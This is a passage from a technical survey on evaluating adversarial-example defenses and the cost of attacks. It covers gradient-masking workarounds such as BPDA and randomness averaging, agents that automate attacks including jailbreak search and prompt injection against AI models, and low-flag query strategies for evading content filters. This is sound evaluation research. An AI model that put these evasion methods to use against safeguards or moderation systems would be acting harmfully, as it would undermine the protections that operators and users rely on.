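Suppose rounding to one bit turns a pixel of 0.47 into 0. The true slope is zero, but the stand-in slope, taken at the rounded image, shows that a brighter pixel would favour "dog". The attacker raises the pixel by 0.02, and the output stays the same because 0.49 also rounds to 0. The next step takes the pixel to 0.51, which rounds to 1, and the network's output changes. The stand-in slopes are slightly wrong, so the attack needs more steps than usual. If a defense's preprocessing changes the image a good deal, the attacker needs a smooth function that imitates it. This method is called backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA.

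Athalye and colleagues found that, on two defenses, replacing the non-differentiable step when computing both the network's output and the gradient either didn't work or was many times less effective than replacing it only for the gradient. Warren He and colleagues had left rounding out of both computations when they attacked feature squeezing, which may be why their attack on rounding alone needed such large changes on CIFAR-10.

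Randomness causes a different problem, because the slope changes every time the defense runs. The attacker can average it over several runs:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_r\big[f_r(x)\big] \approx \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_x f_{r_i}(x)$$

One defense switches off hidden units at random. Its inventors had tested it only against an attack that takes a single step along a single gradient. Athalye and colleagues reduced its accuracy to 0% within an L∞ limit of 0.031 by averaging the gradient over ten random draws and fixing a division by numbers close to zero. Carlini and colleagues advise testers to freeze the randomness first. If the attack still fails, it has some other fault, which the tester should fix before turning the randomness back on.

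### How strong an attack to run, and what to report

Carlini and colleagues expect white-box attacks with an L∞ limit of 8/255 to converge within 100 or 1,000 steps on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers. Black-box attacks may need more than 100,000 queries, and one white-box attack they cite needed a million steps. They recommend doubling the number of steps to see whether the attack succeeds more often. If it does, the first result overstated the defense's robustness. They also recommend at least ten random starting points.

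The tester should also raise the distortion limit until the attack succeeds on every image. Some results are impossible at large limits. For example, the median MNIST digit is at an L2 distance of less than 9 from a real image of some other digit, so nobody can credibly report a median distance above 9 to the nearest adversarial example.

Different attacks often succeed on different images, and the average for each attack hides this. Suppose one attack fools the classifier on images 1 to 5 out of ten and another on images 4 to 8. Each leaves 50% robust accuracy, but an attacker who can try both fools eight images and leaves 20%. With $r(x,a) = 1$ if the classifier still gets image $x$ right under attack $a$, and 0 otherwise, the figure to report for $N$ images is

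$$\frac{1}{N} \sum_x \min_a \, r(x, a)$$

Carlini and colleagues admit that in practice the single best attack often gets close to this number.

### Signs of gradient masking

Athalye and colleagues list five results that should make a tester suspect gradient masking:

- A single-step attack succeeds more often than one that takes many steps. The longer attack is probably getting stuck.
- A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box one, although the white-box attacker has all the same information and more.
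- An attack with no limit on distortion fails on some images. Any classifier gives way if the attacker can change everything.
- Random guessing, with 100,000 tries or more, finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.
- A much larger distortion limit doesn't raise the success rate.

Each of these signs means that a stronger attack exists than the one the tester ran. The black-box sign appeared in the published results for thermometer encoding, a defense that replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. On a ten-level scale, for example, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Combined with adversarial training, the defense kept 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under its inventors' white-box attack, but only 67% on adversarial examples they had made for another network.

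A defense can also mask its gradients without showing any of these signs. Black-box attacks do badly on randomized defenses, and those that need the classifier's confidence fail when the defense rounds its outputs. The Boundary Attack avoids the rounding problem because it uses only the predicted class.

### The signs in defensive distillation

The published results on distillation, all for MNIST networks at $T = 100$, clearly show some of these signs. The original white-box attack almost never succeeded, yet nearly all of Carlini and Wagner's high-confidence adversarial examples transferred from an ordinary network to a distilled one. The two tests didn't share a limit on distortion, so the comparison isn't exact, but a gap that large would have justified a closer look at the white-box attack.

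Comparing single-step and many-step attacks is less helpful here. The fast gradient sign method and the many-step saliency map attack both failed nearly every time, though they had different goals and limits. A gradient that rounds to zero stops both kinds of attack, so the comparison doesn't show whether a network is robust or only masks its gradient.

Papernot and McDaniel could have checked whether their attack was working by raising the limit on how much it could change each pixel. They ran the fast gradient sign method with a limit of 0.3. The method multiplies the limit by the sign of each gradient, so when the gradients are zero, it returns the original image at any limit. At a limit of 1, an attacker can replace the digit entirely, so a success rate that stayed near zero could only have meant that the attack was faulty.

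Carlini and Wagner's L∞ attack later succeeded on every image they tested, with an average distortion of 0.18. So there were usually adversarial examples well within the distortion limit at which Papernot and McDaniel's attack had found almost none.

### What adaptive tests found in 2018 and 2020

Athalye and colleagues tested all nine defenses accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, whose inventors claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. One of the nine was proposed for studying adversarial examples and not strictly as a defense. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, they attacked the whole test set and counted any wrong answer as a success. On ImageNet, they attacked 1,000 images and tried to make the model assign each one a randomly chosen wrong class.

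Seven of the nine depended on masked gradients. Athalye and colleagues count six as completely defeated and one as partly defeated, all under the limits that the defenses' own papers had set. The partly defeated one kept 55% accuracy on MNIST. For some of the others, the drop was as follows:

| Defense | Images | Accuracy under attack, first reported | Under Athalye and colleagues' attack |
|---|---|---|---|
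| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| PixelDefend, which redraws the image to look more typical | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| Image transformations such as patching from clean images | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |

The inventors of the resizing defense had considered an attack over many more random choices but dismissed it as computationally impossible. Averaging the gradients over random draws made it feasible. Both defenses that held up were forms of adversarial training, and the accuracy originally reported for one of them was only about 16%. Combining thermometer encoding with adversarial training left 30% accuracy, compared with about 50% for adversarial training alone, apparently because the encoding's inventors had trained the network on a weak attack.

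By 2020 nearly every new defense came with an adaptive test, compared with about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. Tramèr and colleagues asked whether this had made claims of robustness reliable. They chose thirteen defenses from three leading conferences, each to illustrate a different idea, and reported on all of them whatever the result. They got past all thirteen, and most were no more robust than an undefended or otherwise ordinary baseline. The inventors of twelve agreed that the attacks worked, and those of the thirteenth didn't reply.

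Tramèr and colleagues picked their thirteen defenses as examples, so breaking all thirteen does not give a failure rate for defenses in general. The 2018 sample gives a better estimate because it covered a whole class of papers at one conference. The 2020 paper is more useful as evidence about how defenders test their work. Its attacks used no new techniques and were simpler than those the defenders had run. The defenders had often reused an attack that beat an earlier defense without considering how it should change. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still describes the field as a cycle of new defenses and adaptive breaks. It names adversarial training and randomized smoothing as the approaches that withstand such tests, though both have serious drawbacks.

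### Handing the work to AI agents

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody could automate adaptive attacks, because each defense needed its own attack. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could produce these attacks. They searched about 612,000 papers for defenses of image classifiers with public code, narrowed them to 211 that differed enough from one another, and got 46 to run. These yielded 51 implementations, and the researchers added 24 tidy versions from a student course. The language-model agent received the code, 1,000 images and a limit on how much it could distort them. It succeeded if it brought the classifier's accuracy below half its normal level.

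The agent had to get the defense running, make it differentiable, try a single-step attack and then build a many-step one. Using Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it completed the first stage for 31 real defenses, the second for 22, the third for 13 and the fourth for 11. Half of the 40 failures came at the first stage, before any attack began. None of the models broke any of the 16 defenses written for an old version of the programming library TensorFlow, mostly because they kept calling functions that version doesn't have. When the agent encountered masked gradients at the last stage, it never found a way around them.

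The final version of *AutoAdvExBench* gives higher figures. A group of agents broke 37% of the real defenses and 87% of the student exercises. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 30% of the real defenses and the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 13%, although they did almost equally well on the exercises. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures probably understate what agents could do in late 2026. When an agent breaks a defense, that is useful evidence that the defense is weak, though Carlini, Rando and colleagues caution that they may have run simplified or badly tuned versions of some defenses. An agent may also fail to break a defense only because it couldn't install the software.

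Agents have since developed new attacks. In *Claudini* (2026), they started from a library of more than 30 existing methods for attacking language models, proposed new ones, tested them within a fixed computing budget, and built on the results without human help. Against GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an OpenAI model, the best new method had a success rate of up to 80% on requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, compared with less than 50% for existing methods. The agents did much worse without the library, so they were mainly recombining and improving human ideas. *Claudini* proposes that any new defense should at least survive this kind of search. That seems reasonable for models whose parameters the tester can read, since these attacks need them.

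*AutoDojo* (2026) automates adaptive tests for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page that an AI agent will read. Of the ten defenses it tests, five had stopped a fixed attack almost completely, but the adaptive version got past four of those five. Some defenses that constrain the whole system, not just the model's prompt, still gave protection. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) also broke well-known defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection, using stronger attacks that included attempts by human attackers.

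*Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) grades how well AI agents assess robustness, partly using models it calls hardened. These models were trained on images from the fast gradient sign method, a single-step attack, and resist that attack better. Carlini and colleagues had warned in 2019 that such training can mask gradients. If that happened here, an agent that relied on the single-step attack could get credit for calling a weak model robust.

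### Why language models are harder to test

Rando and colleagues argue that evaluation has become harder with language models, for reasons that affect nearly every stage of the procedure. The tester can't set a sensible limit on the attack, because a harmful answer is unacceptable whatever prompt produced it. There is also no obvious loss to optimize. Attackers often maximize the probability that the answer begins with a phrase like "Sure, I can help", which is only a rough proxy for harm. Text changes in whole tokens, so gradients are a poor guide for the search. In the studies Rando and colleagues cite, human attackers still beat automated ones. *Claudini* suggests that automated attacks have improved since, though it didn't compare them with human attacks.

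Measuring success is difficult too. Testers usually ask another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful, and such judges often count any answer that isn't a refusal as harmful. If a defense filters answers with a model similar to the judge, both will miss some of the same harmful answers, and the defense can score almost perfectly while letting them through. Because companies update their models without notice, another team may be unable to repeat the test on the same system.

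Rando and colleagues consider the reply that these difficulties are part of real security, and that the small pixel changes of earlier work were a toy problem. They don't dispute that attacks on real systems are worth demonstrating, but they want researchers who claim scientific progress to work on narrower problems with precise limits, where others can check the result. This is good advice for a partial defense, because nobody can tell whether attacks have become harder if each team counts success differently.

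### The evaluator's effort

An attacker who knows the defense can still build a weak attack. Without adversarial training, thermometer encoding kept 50% accuracy against an attack its inventors designed for it, but 0% against Athalye and colleagues' attack within the same limit. Both attacks were adaptive and both teams had full access, so the difference came entirely from how well each team built its attack.

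Carlini and colleagues tell testers to imagine an "infinitely thorough" attacker who will spend whatever time the best attack requires. Real testers stop much sooner, sometimes before they have run out of ideas. Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding the 2018 defenses as attacking them, which is a strong argument for publishing code and trained models. Testers who invented the defense also have to try to break their own work, and few outsiders check the result. Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2019 that only one paper re-evaluated existing defenses for every ten that proposed new ones.

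A report that a defense survived adaptive attack should therefore state how hard the testers tried. Carlini and colleagues ask for every attack and its settings, including the number of steps. Tramèr and colleagues complain that papers usually show only the attack that worked, and they describe their own failed attempts as well. Carlini, Rando and colleagues add running time and computing cost. The report should also give the hours of expert work and the testers' experience of breaking similar defenses. If robust accuracy fell from 60% to 45% and then to 38% over three weeks of work, a fourth week might well have lowered it again. If it stayed at 60% through three weeks of new ideas from people who had broken such defenses before, the figure deserves more trust, though it is still only an upper bound.

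## Measuring what an attack costs

The cost of an attack includes steps, running time and hours of expert work. These are measured in different units, and a cost that stops one attacker may hardly matter to another. Research on adversarial examples usually reports only distortion or the number of queries. People who rate ciphers, safes and payment terminals have worked on the same problem for longer, and some of their methods also apply to classifiers.

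### What each measure misses

Distortion is easy to report because every altered image has some. But a larger change hurts the attacker only if it makes the image less useful, for example by making a person who sees it suspicious. Someone who posts banned pictures on a social network wants viewers to recognize them, and may not care if the noise is visible. Distortion also doesn't measure how hard the image was to find. A defense can greatly increase either the distortion or the search time without changing the other.

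Computing time is easy to convert into money, but it depends on the machine and the code, and both improve. The attack adapted to the MNIST squeezing detector took 20 seconds per image, 60 times as long as the ordinary attack. If a suitable machine rents for two dollars an hour (an assumed price), the adapted attack costs about one cent per image.

Expert time may well be the largest resource needed to break a new defense, but few papers report the hours. The hours are also hard to compare, since someone who has broken ten similar defenses may do in an afternoon what takes a beginner a month. A fair count includes hours spent on failed ideas, because an attacker has to spend those too. AI agents that write attacks complicate the count further by replacing some expert work with computing time.

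Measuring every cost in money makes costs comparable, but attackers face different prices. Computing is free for a student who can use a university's machines or a criminal with a stolen cloud account, but not for a criminal who rents machines. The risk of getting caught varies even more. It is close to zero for someone who searches for adversarial examples on their own computer, but someone who sends attempts to a live service might lose a free account or a job, or face prosecution.

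The number of queries matters only to attackers who have to use the live system. It is a fair measure of their cost if the service charges a flat fee per query and does nothing else to hinder attacks, but services worth attacking usually take other measures too.

### Why flagged queries cost more

Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, object to counting all queries alike. Many of the classifiers that people want to evade exist to catch bad content, such as malware or pornography. A query that the classifier accepts looks like ordinary use. A query that it flags may lead the operator to restrict, suspend or close the account. They therefore write the attacker's cost as

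$$\text{cost} = Q_{\text{total}} \cdot c_0 + Q_{\text{flagged}} \cdot c_{\text{flagged}}$$

where $Q_{\text{total}}$ counts all queries, $c_0$ is the small cost of sending any query, $Q_{\text{flagged}}$ counts the flagged ones, and $c_{\text{flagged}}$ is the extra cost of each flag.

Earlier black-box attacks had tried to reduce only the total number of queries. The Boundary Attack needed over 100,000 queries to find small changes reliably, and its successors needed 10 to 1,000 times fewer. But when Debenedetti and his co-authors ran several of these attacks on ImageNet and treated the image's original class as the banned content, the classifier flagged at least half of the queries in every attack. It flagged 953 of the 1,752 queries made by HopSkipJump, the most efficient of the L2 attacks, and 244 of the 328 made by RayS, an L∞ attack.

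So many queries raise flags because of how the attacks search. Suppose an attacker has a banned image and an altered version that the filter accepts, and wants to find the point between them where the filter's answer changes. If the attacker divides the line between the images into 10,000 steps and keeps halving the interval, the search takes about 14 queries, of which perhaps seven raise flags. The attacker could instead start at the accepted image and move one step at a time towards the banned one. That can take thousands of queries, but only the last one raises a flag. As a compromise, the attacker can take up to 100 large steps until one is flagged, then go back one large step and cover that gap in up to 100 small steps. This takes at most 200 queries and raises two flags. The paper's title refers to a similar puzzle about finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall without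 breaking many eggs.

They tried this on a commercial detector of sexual images, with an L∞ limit of 32/255. RayS needed 225 queries, 172 of which were flagged. Their stealthier version needed 311, but only 79 were flagged. Under Meta's published rules, an account can't post for a day after seven violations, so they estimate that the stealthier attack would need 12 accounts and RayS 25. They had to calculate these numbers because the detector they attacked didn't penalize flagged queries. The estimates may also be too high, because an attacker could wait a day and keep using the same account until the tenth violation, which brings a 30-day restriction. The stealthier attack would then need eight accounts and RayS 18.

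By the paper's formula, the stealthier version of RayS is cheaper almost regardless of the penalty. It makes 86 more queries but raises 93 fewer flags, so it saves money once a flag costs about as much as an ordinary query. The same approach works much less well for L2 attacks. The paper's stealthiest L2 attack, built on HopSkipJump, cut the flagged queries on ImageNet from 953 to about 610 but raised the unflagged ones from about 800 to 1.1 million, or some 3,300 extra queries for each flag avoided. The paper's guess, based on the published rules of Facebook and Twitter, is that a flag costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as an ordinary query, so this attack might or might not save money. It would also be slow, because at Twitter's limit of 2,400 posts a day, one account would need more than a year to send the queries.

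*Rewriting the Budget* (2025) extends the idea with attacks that minimize the total cost, whatever each of the two kinds of query costs. One of its methods modifies the halving search to rely less on expensive queries.

Assigning every flag the same cost is a simplification. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) argues that even a few hundred flagged queries are enough to make defenders suspicious. If so, the cost per flag rises as flags accumulate, and the last flag before the operator notices a pattern costs far more than the first. An attacker can spread the flags over many accounts, but then has to keep the operator from linking the accounts.

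Transfer attacks avoid the problem because the attacker sends the target only the finished image. But they succeed less often, and an attacker who trains a substitute on the target's answers has to send some content that the target will flag. Debenedetti and colleagues suggest rating black-box defenses by how many flagged queries an attacker needs before succeeding. This measure makes sense for a content filter on a website but is no use for a model that attackers can download.

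### How other fields rate resistance

The oldest of these measures is the work factor, which compares the resources needed to get around a security mechanism with those the attacker has. Saltzer and Schroeder included it in their 1975 principles for protecting information in computers. For example, the strength of a password of six lower-case letters depends on whether the attacker can guess offline. Someone typing one guess every ten seconds would need 98 years to try all 26⁶ (about 309 million) possibilities, while a program making a billion guesses a second offline would need less than a third of a second.

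Saltzer and Schroeder warned that the work factor applies only imperfectly to computer systems. An attacker who finds a mistake in the login program doesn't have to guess the password. The same problem arises with classifiers. Someone who had measured the work needed to fool a distilled network with the original saliency map attack would have got a very large figure, which would have fallen sharply once Carlini and Wagner modified the attack.

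Schechter (2002), in *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, extends the idea to whole systems. He defines the cost to break as the lowest expected cost for anyone to discover and exploit a vulnerability. On this view, a system that costs at least 1,000 dollars to break can protect 100 dollars from a thief who wants money. A footnote adds the condition that the thief can't spread the cost over ten or more thefts.

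Schechter also proposes measuring the cost to break a system by offering rewards. If a company buys a working exploit for 5,000 dollars, the cost to break is at most 5,000 dollars, because a criminal could have bought it for the same price. If the company offers 5,000 dollars for every new vulnerability and repairs each one until the reports stop, it can claim that breaking the system costs at least that much. The upper bound also applies to classifiers, but the lower bound doesn't, because nobody knows how to repair adversarial examples one by one, and the reports would probably never stop.

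Schechter uses real people and real prices because "omnipotent adversaries don't break into systems, people do". Every partial defense would look worthless against the infinitely thorough attacker that Carlini and colleagues imagine.

Safe makers advertise how many minutes of attack a safe can withstand. UL's (2009) bulletin on its standard for burglary-resistant safes lists classes from TL-15, for attacks with tools on the door and front, to TXTL-60X6, for attacks with tools, torches and explosives on the door and body. According to the dealer Safe & Vault Store, the number in a TL rating is the minutes of net working time the safe must withstand. The dealer adds that the clock stops whenever the tool comes off the safe, and that the testers have the blueprints and may take the safe apart before they start.

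In classifier terms, these testers are adaptive attackers with white-box access. The rating counts only the time they take to open a safe once they know how, not the time they spend studying the design. That suits a widely sold product, since a burglar can buy one and practise on it, and it would suit a published classifier for the same reason. The owner can use the rating to work out how soon someone has to respond to the alarm, but it doesn't guarantee that the safe will keep a burglar out for good.

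### Points for time, skill and access

The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products, combines several costs into one score, called the attack potential. The current evaluation method, Common Criteria (2022), has evaluators record the time, expertise, knowledge of the product, opportunity and equipment that an attack requires. IPA, a Japanese government agency for information technology, gives the points from an earlier edition. ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025), a document from the EU's cybersecurity agency that was not yet legally binding when it came out, has its own scale for devices such as payment terminals. It scores an attack twice, once for working it out and once for repeating it on another device:

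| Factor | IPA, any product | ENISA, working the attack out | ENISA, repeating it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | under a day 0, a week 1, two weeks 2, a month 4 | under an hour 0, a day 1, a week 2, a month 3, longer 5 | 0, 2, 3, 4, 7 |
| Expertise | layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6 | layman 0, proficient 1, expert 2, experts in several fields 5 | 0, 1, 3, 6 |
| Knowledge of the product | public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7 | public 0, restricted 2, sensitive 3 | 0, 2, 4 |
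| Opportunity for access | unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 | unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 2, difficult 4 | 0, 1, 3, 5 |
| Equipment | standard 0, specialized 4, custom-made 7 | none 0, standard 1, specialized 3, custom-made 5, several custom-made 7 | 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 |
| One copy of the device | – | non-functional 1, functional 2, fully operational 4 | 1, 2, 4 |

In IPA's example, an expert modifies an attack tool from the internet and succeeds within two weeks. That scores 2 for time, 6 for expertise and 4 for the modified tool, a total of 12. A product must withstand attacks of up to 9 points at the standard's first three assurance levels and up to 13 at the fourth, so this flaw would fail a product at level four but not at level three. Unlike in most research on adversarial examples, a product can pass under this scheme despite a known, working attack if the attack is hard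 enough for the product's intended use.

ENISA's two columns separate what it takes to work out an attack once from what it takes to repeat it on each further target. The person repeating the attack has a step-by-step script and needn't be the one who wrote it. Under ENISA's rules, as a new type of attack becomes familiar, the certification body decides when the time and expertise spent developing it stop adding points. Unattended machine time counts at one third, since a computer can work 24 hours a day and a person only eight.

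But ENISA then adds the two parts into a single total, which hides the distinction. Suppose experts in several fields need more than a month and custom-made equipment to work out an attack, but a layman can then repeat it in under an hour without tools. The attack scores 17 for working it out and 5 for repeating it, counting the copies of the device. Now suppose a competent amateur can work out a different attack within a week, but each repetition takes an expert several weeks and most of a day's access to the device. This attack scores 6 and 16. Both total 22, in the band ENISA calls "Enhanced-Basic". If someone publishes scripts for both, the first attack becomes much more dangerous than the second, because anyone can then use it.

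We also can't compare points with what the attacker stands to gain. An attack that scores 22 isn't twice as expensive as one that scores 11. To tell whether an attack is profitable, we need at least a rough estimate of its cost in money.

### The expected cost of one success

Suppose that each attempt costs the attacker $c$ and has a chance $p$ of succeeding unnoticed. It also has a chance $d$ of getting the attacker caught, which brings a penalty $B$, such as the price of a new account. On average, an attempt then costs $c + dB$. An attacker who succeeds one time in ten needs ten attempts for each success on average, and in general $1/p$ attempts, so

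$$\text{expected cost per success} = \frac{c + dB}{p}$$

The penalty term assumes that attackers weigh the expected punishment as they would any other cost. *A Simulation Model of IS Security* makes the same assumption, taken from Becker's 1968 work on the economics of crime, but notes that real attackers are more varied.

The following figures are invented. An attempt costs one dollar and the penalty for getting caught is 20 dollars:

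| Case | Chance of undetected success | Chance of getting caught | Cost per success in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 0.5 | 0 | 1 / 0.5 = 2 |
| Defense, static attacker | 0.1 | 0.6 | (1 + 12) / 0.1 = 130 |
| Defense, adaptive attacker | 0.4 | 0.1 | (1 + 2) / 0.4 = 7.50 |

The defense cuts the static attacker's success rate to a fifth and multiplies the cost of each success by 65. Most of that increase comes from the penalty for getting caught. Without the penalty, the static attacker would pay only 10 dollars per success, so the detector is worth much more to a defender who can punish the attackers it catches.

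Against an adaptive attacker, the defense raises the cost per success from 2 dollars to 7.50. But this attacker first has to work out the attack, at a one-off cost $F$. Spread over $N$ targets, it brings the average cost of each success to

$$\frac{F}{N} + \frac{c + dB}{p}$$

with $p$ and $d$ taken from the adapted attack. Let the one-off cost be 5,000 dollars. Adapting saves 122.50 dollars on every target, so it pays once the number of targets exceeds 5,000 / 122.50, or 40.8. An attacker with 40 targets would pay 132.50 dollars for each by adapting and should stick to the static attack. With 41 targets the figure is 129.45 dollars, and adapting is slightly cheaper. It falls to 12.50 dollars with 1,000 targets and 8 dollars with 10,000.

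This comparison assumes that the attacker would otherwise pay 130 dollars per success. If a success is worth only 50 dollars, nobody will use the static attack, and the attacker will either give up or adapt. Adapting is then profitable only if the average cost falls below 50 dollars, which takes 118 targets. If a success is worth 5 dollars, an attacker would lose money even with a free copy of the adapted attack, although attacking the undefended system would have been profitable. A defense that multiplies the cost by less than four can therefore stop attacks with a small payoff.

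Attackers also don't know in advance whether their work will succeed. If each $5,000 of work has a 50% chance of producing a working attack, the expected one-off cost is $10,000 and the break-even point rises to 82 targets. But an attacker who adapts a method that already works on a similar defense may pay much less than $5,000.

### What happens when attackers share

Sharing an attack lowers the one-off cost for everyone except the person who developed it. If ten attackers split the 5,000 dollars equally, each needs five targets to break even. If the inventor sells the attack for 200 dollars, a buyer needs two. If the inventor publishes it and others spend 50 dollars' worth of time getting the code to run, adapting pays from the first target, at 57.50 dollars instead of 130. After publication, the 5,000-dollar development cost no longer protects anyone, and the defense is worth only what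 it adds to the cost per target.

A defender can reimpose some of the one-off cost by changing the defense. If a change makes the old attack useless and a new one costs another 5,000 dollars, the attacker has to find 41 targets before the next change. This works only if the change forces the attacker to start again. Retraining a detector on new data may not do that, since Carlini and Wagner fooled a detector most of the time with attacks built against a separately trained copy.

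Evaluations need to measure the effort per target just as carefully. Some attacks on classifiers require a fresh search for every image, which takes computing time but no new ideas. In others, the attacker finds one change that works on many images and can reuse it with almost no extra work. If an evaluation reports only the total hours for 100 successes, readers can't tell how long the next 100 would take.

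### Where the formula goes wrong

The formula treats attempts as independent. Suppose instead that the static attack always works on one image in ten and never on the others. The success rate is still 0.1, and an attacker who can use any image still pays 130 dollars per success on average. But an attacker who needs one particular image to work has a 90% chance of never succeeding, however much they spend. Testers should report how often repeated attempts on the same target succeed, as well as the average success rate over many targets.

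It also assumes that an attacker who gets caught can take the penalty and carry on. If getting caught ends the attack for good, the relevant measure is the chance of succeeding before being caught, $p/(p+d)$. With the invented figures, that is 14% for the static attacker and 80% for the adaptive one. The original formula fits a spammer with a supply of accounts fairly well. The chance of success is a better measure for an employee trying to fool a fraud detector at work, who may lose their job after the first alarm.

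Even when the assumptions hold, a ratio can mislead. If every amount in the example were a hundred times smaller, the static attacker would pay $1.30 instead of $0.02. That is still 65 times as much, but it would hardly matter to someone who expects to steal $500. In practice, the squeezing detector causes a large increase in computing time that costs about a cent. Conversely, a defense that adds only 20% to the cost of a $100,000 attack takes another $20,000 from the attacker. An evaluation should report the dollar amounts and the prices behind them, so that readers can substitute their own prices.

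### What the defender pays

Defenders have costs too, mostly from ordinary inputs, which usually far outnumber attacks. Suppose a service checks a million legitimate images a day with a detector that wrongly rejects 5% of them, and each wrong rejection costs ten cents in complaints and reviews. The defender then pays 5,000 dollars a day, which in this invented case is also what the attacker pays once to adapt.

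A defense also adds computation for every input. The squeezing detector for CIFAR-10 runs the classifier four times per image, and the dropout detector runs it 50 times. A simple probe on a language model adds almost no computation.

The accuracy lost to a defense is harder to measure than it looks. *TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026) studies defenses against backdoors, which are hidden triggers that an attacker plants in a model during training. Researchers usually report how much accuracy a poisoned model loses under the defense. Xu, Xu and Zhu also applied eight defenses to nearly identical models that had no working backdoor. Seven lowered the accuracy of these models too, by between 0.13 and 5.70 percentage points, and the eighth usually ruined them.

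They also found that a defense's apparent effect on accuracy depends on how well the model was trained beforehand. Three related defenses, which retrain or prune the model, seemed to improve the accuracy of backdoor-free models by 1.84 points on average when the original training had never lowered the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the parameters. With a better training schedule, the same defenses reduced accuracy by 0.78 points. The apparent gain came from completing the original training. The same mistake is possible with defenses against adversarial examples, and comparing the defended model with an equally well-trained undefended one avoids it.

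The defender's costs also rise with the attacker's. A detector with a stricter threshold catches more attempts, which raises $d$ and lowers $p$, but it also rejects more legitimate inputs. Any detector can make attacks look very expensive if its threshold is strict enough, so a figure for the attacker's cost means little without the false-positive rate at the same threshold.

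## The two defenses compared by the cost that remains

The figures in papers on distillation and squeezing cover much of the attacker's one-off and per-target costs, though the papers don't separate the two. The distortions below are average L2 distances, and each ratio is the distortion with the defense divided by the distortion without it. Carlini and Wagner measured the distortions for distillation, and He and colleagues measured them for squeezing. The search time and false-positive rates for squeezing come from Xu and colleagues.

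| | Defensive distillation | Feature squeezing |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker must learn | Training at a high temperature inflates the logits, so gradients round to zero | Which squeezers and threshold the detector uses, or only that very confident wrong answers survive squeezing |
| One-off cost | Finding the cause, then making a small change to an attack (nobody reports the hours) | Getting gradients through the median filter and working around the rounding, or raising one setting of an existing attack (nobody reports the hours) |
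| Cost per target after adapting | A slightly larger change to the image | A larger change to the image and, with the adapted attack, a longer search |
| Distortion on MNIST | 1.76 → 2.2, ratio 1.25 | 1.38 → 4.76, ratio 3.4 |
| Distortion on CIFAR-10 | 0.33 → 0.60, ratio 1.8 | 0.214 → 0.601, ratio 2.8 |
| Added computing time per image | No figure, probably close to none | About 60 times as long on MNIST, or 20 seconds in all; no figure for CIFAR-10 |
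| False positives | None, because it rejects nothing | 3.98% on MNIST, 4.93% on CIFAR-10, 8.33% on ImageNet |
| What remains once the attack is public | Almost nothing on MNIST, perhaps an invisible extra change on CIFAR-10 | The larger change, which people may notice on MNIST but hardly on CIFAR-10 |

### What the ratios can and can't compare

The matching average distortions of 0.60 for the two defended CIFAR-10 networks are a coincidence and don't show that the defenses are equally strong. Carlini and Wagner required the attack to produce a randomly chosen wrong class, while He and colleagues accepted any wrong class, which is easier. The two teams also attacked different networks, and Carlini and Wagner warn that results for different models aren't directly comparable even within one paper. In their example, an attack has to change ten times as many pixels on ImageNet as on MNIST, but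 ImageNet images have 114 times as many pixels.

Comparing raw distortions across papers can even lead to the absurd conclusion that a stricter threshold makes a detector easier to evade. The adapted attack on the MNIST squeezing detector needed an average distortion of 4.76 at a threshold of 0.3076. When Xu and colleagues reran it against a threshold about a hundred times stricter, the average was only 2.80. The rerun also used a different classifier, and its average covers only the 68% of images on which the attack succeeded, presumably the easier ones.

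Dividing each defended figure by the undefended figure from the same paper removes much of this problem, because the attacker's goal is the same in both. But it still compares a targeted attack on distillation with an untargeted attack on squeezing. Carlini and Wagner describe an untargeted attack as a shortcut for trying every wrong class and keeping the nearest result, so their results for the easiest wrong class allow a closer comparison. For that class, distillation raised the distortion from 1.36 to 1.7 on MNIST (a ratio of 1.25) and from 0.17 to 0.36 on CIFAR-10 (a ratio of 2.1).

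The two papers' undefended networks also seem to have been about equally easy to fool. On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner's easiest-class figure of 1.36 is close to He and colleagues' 1.38. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner's 0.17 includes the roughly one-fifth of images that the classifier already got wrong and that needed no change. Without them, the figure is about 0.21, compared with 0.214 in the squeezing tests.

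With the goals matched in this way, squeezing is still well ahead on MNIST, at 3.4 against 1.25, but on CIFAR-10 it leads by only 2.8 to 2.1. A different pair of networks or a better search could eliminate that smaller difference, so the figures don't establish which defense requires more distortion from the attacker on photographs.

The squeezing column also combines results from different versions of the detector. The distortion ratios come from detectors with a threshold of 0.3076, which Xu and colleagues chose for MNIST and never proposed for CIFAR-10. The false-positive rates come from the final detectors. A defender therefore can't assume that a detector with a 4.93% false-positive rate on CIFAR-10 would also have a distortion ratio of 2.8.

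The final CIFAR-10 detector also rounds less coarsely, to five bits instead of the three that He and colleagues attacked. On MNIST, He and colleagues tested every depth from one to eight bits. The distortion needed for a successful attack was 3.86 at one bit, 1.69 at two and 1.43 at three. At higher depths it stayed close to 1.38, the figure for unrounded images. If photographs follow a similar pattern at somewhat higher depths, five-bit rounding adds little, and most of the final detector's protection must come from its two smoothing filters.

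### What an attacker still pays

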